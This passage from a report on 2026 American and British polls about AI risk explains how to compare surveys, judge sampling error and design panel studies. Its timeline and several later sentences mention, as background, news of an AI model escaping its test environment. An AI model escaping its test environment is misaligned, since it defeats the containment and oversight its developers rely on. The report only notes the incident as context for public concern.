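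paddo described Amodei's proposal as a plan to keep building. The Associated Press report in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described company leaders as calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can build more slowly without stopping. But they leave very different impressions, so people who heard about the essay didn't all hear the same message.

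By September 15, *Time* had published a long article about the alarm inside the industry, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). Pollsters were already at work. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* on September 18, the same day The Economist/YouGov (2026) began interviewing. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, followed a week later with the poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll published its results on September 30.

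Several of these pollsters had also asked about AI in the spring, including The Economist/YouGov (2026) and CBS News (2026) in May. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) lists the interview dates of other surveys. The table lists the events and the polls together.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Poll interviews |
|---|---|---|
| March 19–23 | | Quinnipiac, 1,397 adults |
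| May 9–11 | | Economist/YouGov, 1,549 adults |
| May 13–15 | | CBS News, 2,064 adults |
| June 22–28 | | Pew, 3,488 adults |
| July or August | News breaks of an AI model escaping its test environment | |
| September 5–6 | OpenAI publishes worried blog posts | |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns | |
| September 9 | Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10% | |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his essay | |
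| September 13–15 | | Public First for POLITICO, 2,064 adults |
| September 14 | Trump calls the fears a "hoax" | |
| Published September 18 | | CBS News |
| September 18–21 | | Economist/YouGov |
| September 24–28 | | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults |
| Published September 30 | | Quinnipiac |
| October 9–13 | | Ipsos, 2,545 adults |
| November 3 | Midterm elections | |

The interview dates matter more than the publication dates. Pew published its results on September 16, eight days after Coxon resigned, but it had finished its interviews ten weeks before he resigned. The results were therefore not a reaction to Coxon, though anyone who saw them in the news that week could easily have taken them for one. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans, by 56%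 to 49%.

### Why most comparisons between polls fail

Three polls on whether AI will destroy humanity got very different results, but the differences are much more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from changes in opinion. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News said this outcome was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In June 2026, The Argument's poll of voters put belief in extinction at 27%. In September, 63% told POLITICO's pollster that they saw at least a moderate risk. If the three questions measured the same thing, belief would have roughly halved in eight months and then more than doubled in three.

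In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and in late September, after all the warnings, AP-NORC found that 64% did. The 7-point drop is too large to be chance, but it may not mean the warnings backfired, because the two pollsters used different questions and recruited respondents differently. The least common answer, that AI was moving too slowly, also differed, at 2% in YouGov's poll and 8% in AP-NORC's.

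Democrats were at 77% in May and 76% in September, while Republicans were at 68% and 54%. Trump may not be responsible for the whole Republican drop. Pollsters don't all count the same people as Republicans, since some include independents who lean toward the party, and their panels may also contain different kinds of Republicans. AP-NORC would have to ask its own question again to show whether Republicans had changed their minds.

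How a pollster finds respondents can greatly affect the results. Roser left out polls based on online panels that anyone can join. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

Polls of volunteers measure changes in concern more reliably than they measure its level. If a panel's members are always 5 points more worried than the public, that error cancels out when we subtract one poll's result from the next. But if the news affects who responds, the error can change between polls. After a week of headlines about extinction, worried people may be more willing than usual to take a survey about AI, which would make concern appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

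To measure the effect of the September warnings, we need a question that the same pollster asked in the same words, of the same kind of sample, before and after September 8. Very few questions about AI meet this test.

### How large a change has to be

Even with identical questions, two polls will differ by chance because they interview different people. Suppose a share p₁ of n₁ people give an answer in one poll, and p₂ of n₂ people give it in the next. The standard error of the change is

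√(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

Each term under the square root is the chance variation in one poll. We add them because both polls contribute error to the difference. As with experiments, researchers usually count a change as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

For two polls of 1,500 people each, with answers near 50%, each poll's variance is 0.25/1,500. The standard error of the change between them is then about 1.8 percentage points, so a change has to reach about 3.6 points to be statistically significant. A single poll of that size has a margin of error of 2.5 points. Reporters often compare a change with that smaller number and so announce a shift in opinion too soon.

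The formula ignores weighting, so it understates the uncertainty in most real polls. Pollsters usually allow for weighting in the margins they publish. With those margins, the change needed between two polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or about 1.4 times the margin if the two are equal.

| Poll | People | Margin for a simple random sample | Published margin | Change needed between two such polls |
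|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, May | 1,549 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| CBS News, May | 2,064 | 2.2 points | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September | 2,140 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |

Polls can easily miss a real change at these sizes. If opinion moved by the amount in the last column, a pair of polls would detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change would have to be 2.8 standard errors, which is about 7 points for two polls like The Economist/YouGov's.

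### The question Quinnipiac repeated

The best evidence comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in March and September whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University (2026) also reports the answers from April 2025.

| When | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
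| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Between March and September, the share expecting more harm fell by 2 points. If both polls had about 1,400 respondents, the formula gives a threshold of 3.7 points, or about 5 after allowing for weighting. The true change therefore probably lies between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A small increase in pessimism is possible, but a large one is unlikely, even though the most widely read AI warnings in years came between the two polls.

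How much Coxon seems to have changed opinion depends on which earlier poll is used for comparison. Pessimism rose 9 points between April 2025 and September 2026, but the whole rise had happened by March 2026. Someone who compared only the April and September polls might therefore credit Coxon by mistake. Over the year to March, at least on balance, 7 points came from people who had previously had no opinion and 4 from people who had expected more good than harm.

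Americans' answers to other questions about AI had also become more negative before the September warnings. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) asked a similar question about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. The share who told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development don't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%.

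However, Quinnipiac's repeated question asks whether AI will do more good than harm in daily life, not whether it could cause extinction. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes could become convinced that AI might kill everyone in 2035 and still expect more good than harm day to day. The uneven effects of Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines suggest that this can happen.

### Two striking figures with no baseline

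Quinnipiac's headline figure, the 73% who were concerned about a threat to human survival, is closer to the subject of the warnings. It combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac compared the "more harm than good" answers with those from March but gave no earlier figure for either of these results, so both may have been as high in August.

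The 73% also doesn't measure how many people accepted Coxon and Hubinger's warnings, which were about AI that humans can't control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% may have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI.

The distrust of company leaders is compatible with POLITICO's poll, in which about half of Americans said that leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it. If both polls describe the same public, roughly a quarter or more of Americans must think the leaders are sincere and still not trust them. A person can want someone else in charge because they believe an executive's warning. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust the leaders to make decisions in society's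 best interests.

CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac found similar views: 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. To measure a change since its May poll, CBS would need a question it asked in the same words both times, and the answers would have to differ by about 4 points.

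AP-NORC's 64% is also a single measurement, and it covers many worries besides extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. A question about whether AI is developing too fast doesn't distinguish between those two concerns.

### The YouGov polls in the United States and Britain

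YouGov came to a different conclusion from Quinnipiac, headlining its report on the Economist poll of September 18 to 21 with the claim that concerns about AI "are rising quickly". In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. With samples and weights like those of the May poll, a rise has to exceed about 5 points among all adults, or about 9 points among Democrats, before we can rule out chance. The threshold is higher for Democrats because they make up only about a third of the sample.

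A comparison between waves should also cover the same population. YouGov surveyed adult citizens in May, but one set of its September results covers 1,401 registered voters. Registered voters are older and follow politics more closely than other adults, so comparing them with May's adults could show a change in opinion that never happened.

The YouGov and Quinnipiac results can both be right. People may call a risk "very serious" even if it has nothing to do with their daily lives, so warnings about extinction could plausibly change answers to YouGov's question without changing answers to Quinnipiac's. The timing of YouGov's previous wave matters as much as the size of the increase, because a rise since the spring would include any effect of the escaped AI model, which made the news weeks before Coxon resigned.

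British polls could help separate the effect of the warnings from that of the American election campaign, because Britain had no national election that autumn and Trump does not lead a party there. If concern rose by similar amounts in both countries, the campaign would be an unlikely explanation, but if it rose only in the United States, the warnings alone probably would not explain it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings. Two British polls of 2,000 people each would have to differ by about 3 points, or roughly 4 after weighting, for the change to be distinguishable from sampling error.

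The British results don't distinguish one messenger's effect from another's, because Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei made news in Britain too. A question about AI's "impact" also doesn't measure belief that AI could cause extinction, since respondents may be worried about jobs.

### Why a real effect could be invisible

The warnings could have persuaded many people without showing up in any of these polls. paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's posts, 28 times the number for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. But one person can account for several views, and many viewers live outside the United States. Nobody knows what share of Americans heard about Coxon's resignation or read his reasons for it.

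A national poll averages the people who heard a warning with those who didn't. Suppose half of Americans heard something new in September, and it raised the share of them who think extinction likely by 4 points. The national figure would rise by only 2 points. For an answer near 50%, reliably detecting a 2-point change requires about 9,800 people in each poll, before allowing for weighting. Polls of 1,500 people would usually miss the change, even though it would mean more than 5 million additional adults thought extinction likely.

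People who already agreed with a warning can't move much either. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, more than half of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Coxon may have made some of them more certain, but a person who moves from "somewhat likely" to "very likely" doesn't change the combined total. To detect such a change, pollsters should report each answer separately.

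### What the polls can't separate

Even a large and certain rise in concern wouldn't show which messenger caused it. Coxon had given up shares, Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, and Amodei ran the company. All three spoke within five days. A person who became more worried may have been impressed by Coxon's sacrifice, or may have ignored him until his former boss largely agreed.

Amodei's agreement also made this case unusual. A company normally disputes what a critical former employee says, and the public hears two sides. Here, the heads of several leading companies agreed that there was a danger and endorsed slowing down. The most prominent dissent came from Trump, who opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage. Coxon's warning might have had less effect if Anthropic had denied everything, so the September polls are a poor guide to how the next resignation will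 affect public opinion.

The escaped AI model is another possible cause of the increase. It gave people a reason to believe the warnings when they came, and the incident alone may have worried some people. The incident and the warnings could also have reinforced each other, in which case the increase can't be divided between them.

The midterm elections were eight weeks away when Coxon resigned. Candidates were already arguing about data centers, which Fortune reports had become a prominent issue in major races. An increase in worry about AI that autumn might therefore come from campaign ads about electricity bills. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. This is little sign that either party had won the argument, but people can become more worried about an issue without deciding which party would handle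 it better.

### Whether any change lasted

To show that a warning had a lasting effect, a pollster needs to ask the same question at least three times: before the warning, soon after it, and a month or more later. Without the second poll, the pollster can't tell a rise that faded from no rise at all. If the first is missing, similar results in the two later polls could mean either that the effect lasted or that there never was one.

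No published poll question about extinction or human survival appears to have all three. In an October Ipsos poll, 17% of Americans called AI's effect on society extremely bad and 2% called it extremely good. Strong opinions were therefore mostly negative a month after the warnings, but they may have been just as negative in the summer.

A YouGov question about AI's effects on society comes closer. In early March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected the effects to be mostly or entirely negative, and 16% mostly or entirely positive. YouGov asked about the effects again on November 5 (*Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?*, 2026). If the two samples were like those of a typical Economist/YouGov poll, the negative share in November would have to be at least 52% to show that Americans had become more pessimistic since March. Even then, other news from those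 eight months could have caused the change. If the share were close to 47%, we couldn't tell whether the September warnings had failed to change opinion or had changed it for only a few weeks.

Salience is easier to judge. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. AI was not among the top three, seven weeks after a warning that spread around the world.

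### Which conclusions hold up

In the September polls, most Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and most distrusted the people running AI companies. Americans had become considerably more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives before March, and the warnings had not caused another large increase in that pessimism by the end of September.

YouGov's reports also suggest that concern about AI's risks rose at some point before its September polls. They don't show that Coxon convinced the country, or that everyone ignored him. The 73% doesn't prove that the warnings worked, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and "little changed" doesn't prove that they failed, because the unchanged answers were about something else.

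### What a panel or a random invitation would add

Pollsters could have learned more from a panel, in which the same people are interviewed before and after September 8. Each person's usual level of worry cancels out when the two answers are compared. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the standard error of the change is √(1−r) times that of two separate polls of the same size. With Annenberg's correlation of 0.64, the 3.6-point threshold for 1,500 people falls to about 2.2 points.

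A third interview of Annenberg's 1,241 panel members in late September could have detected a change of about 2.4 points or more since the summer, before allowing for weighting. With two separate samples of that size, the change would have had to be at least 3.9 points to be detected.

A panel can also show whose opinions changed. The figures in this table are invented.

| Panel members | Think extinction likely in August | Think so in late September | Change |
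|---|---|---|---|
| Heard about Coxon's resignation | 30% | 37% | +7 points |
| Hadn't heard about it | 24% | 27% | +3 points |

Concern also rose by about 3 points among people who hadn't heard about the resignation, so something else must have raised it. Subtracting those 3 points leaves 4 that might be due to the resignation. But people who follow the news closely would also have heard about Hubinger, Amodei and the escaped model, so the 4 points could be due to any of these. The calculation also assumes that, without the resignation, concern would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

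Random assignment would remove that assumption. A pollster can't control who hears about a resignation but can invite a random half of a panel to watch a short report about it the next day. Suppose 80% of the invited half then know about the resignation, compared with 40% of the others, and belief in extinction is 2 points higher in the invited half. Then 40% of the invited half learned of the resignation only because of the invitation, so the effect on them was 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 points. This works only if the invitation affects belief solely by informing people of the resignation. An invitation that mentions extinction could worry people who never watch the report.

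Such a study would need about 9,800 people in each half to reliably detect a 2-point difference, or about 5,800 if the pollster adjusts for an earlier answer that has a correlation of 0.64 with the new one. The pollster would also need to have asked about extinction in advance and be ready to send the invitations within a day or two. By the end of the first week of a story like Coxon's, most people in the other half might have heard about it too, so the invitation would make little difference to what anyone knew.
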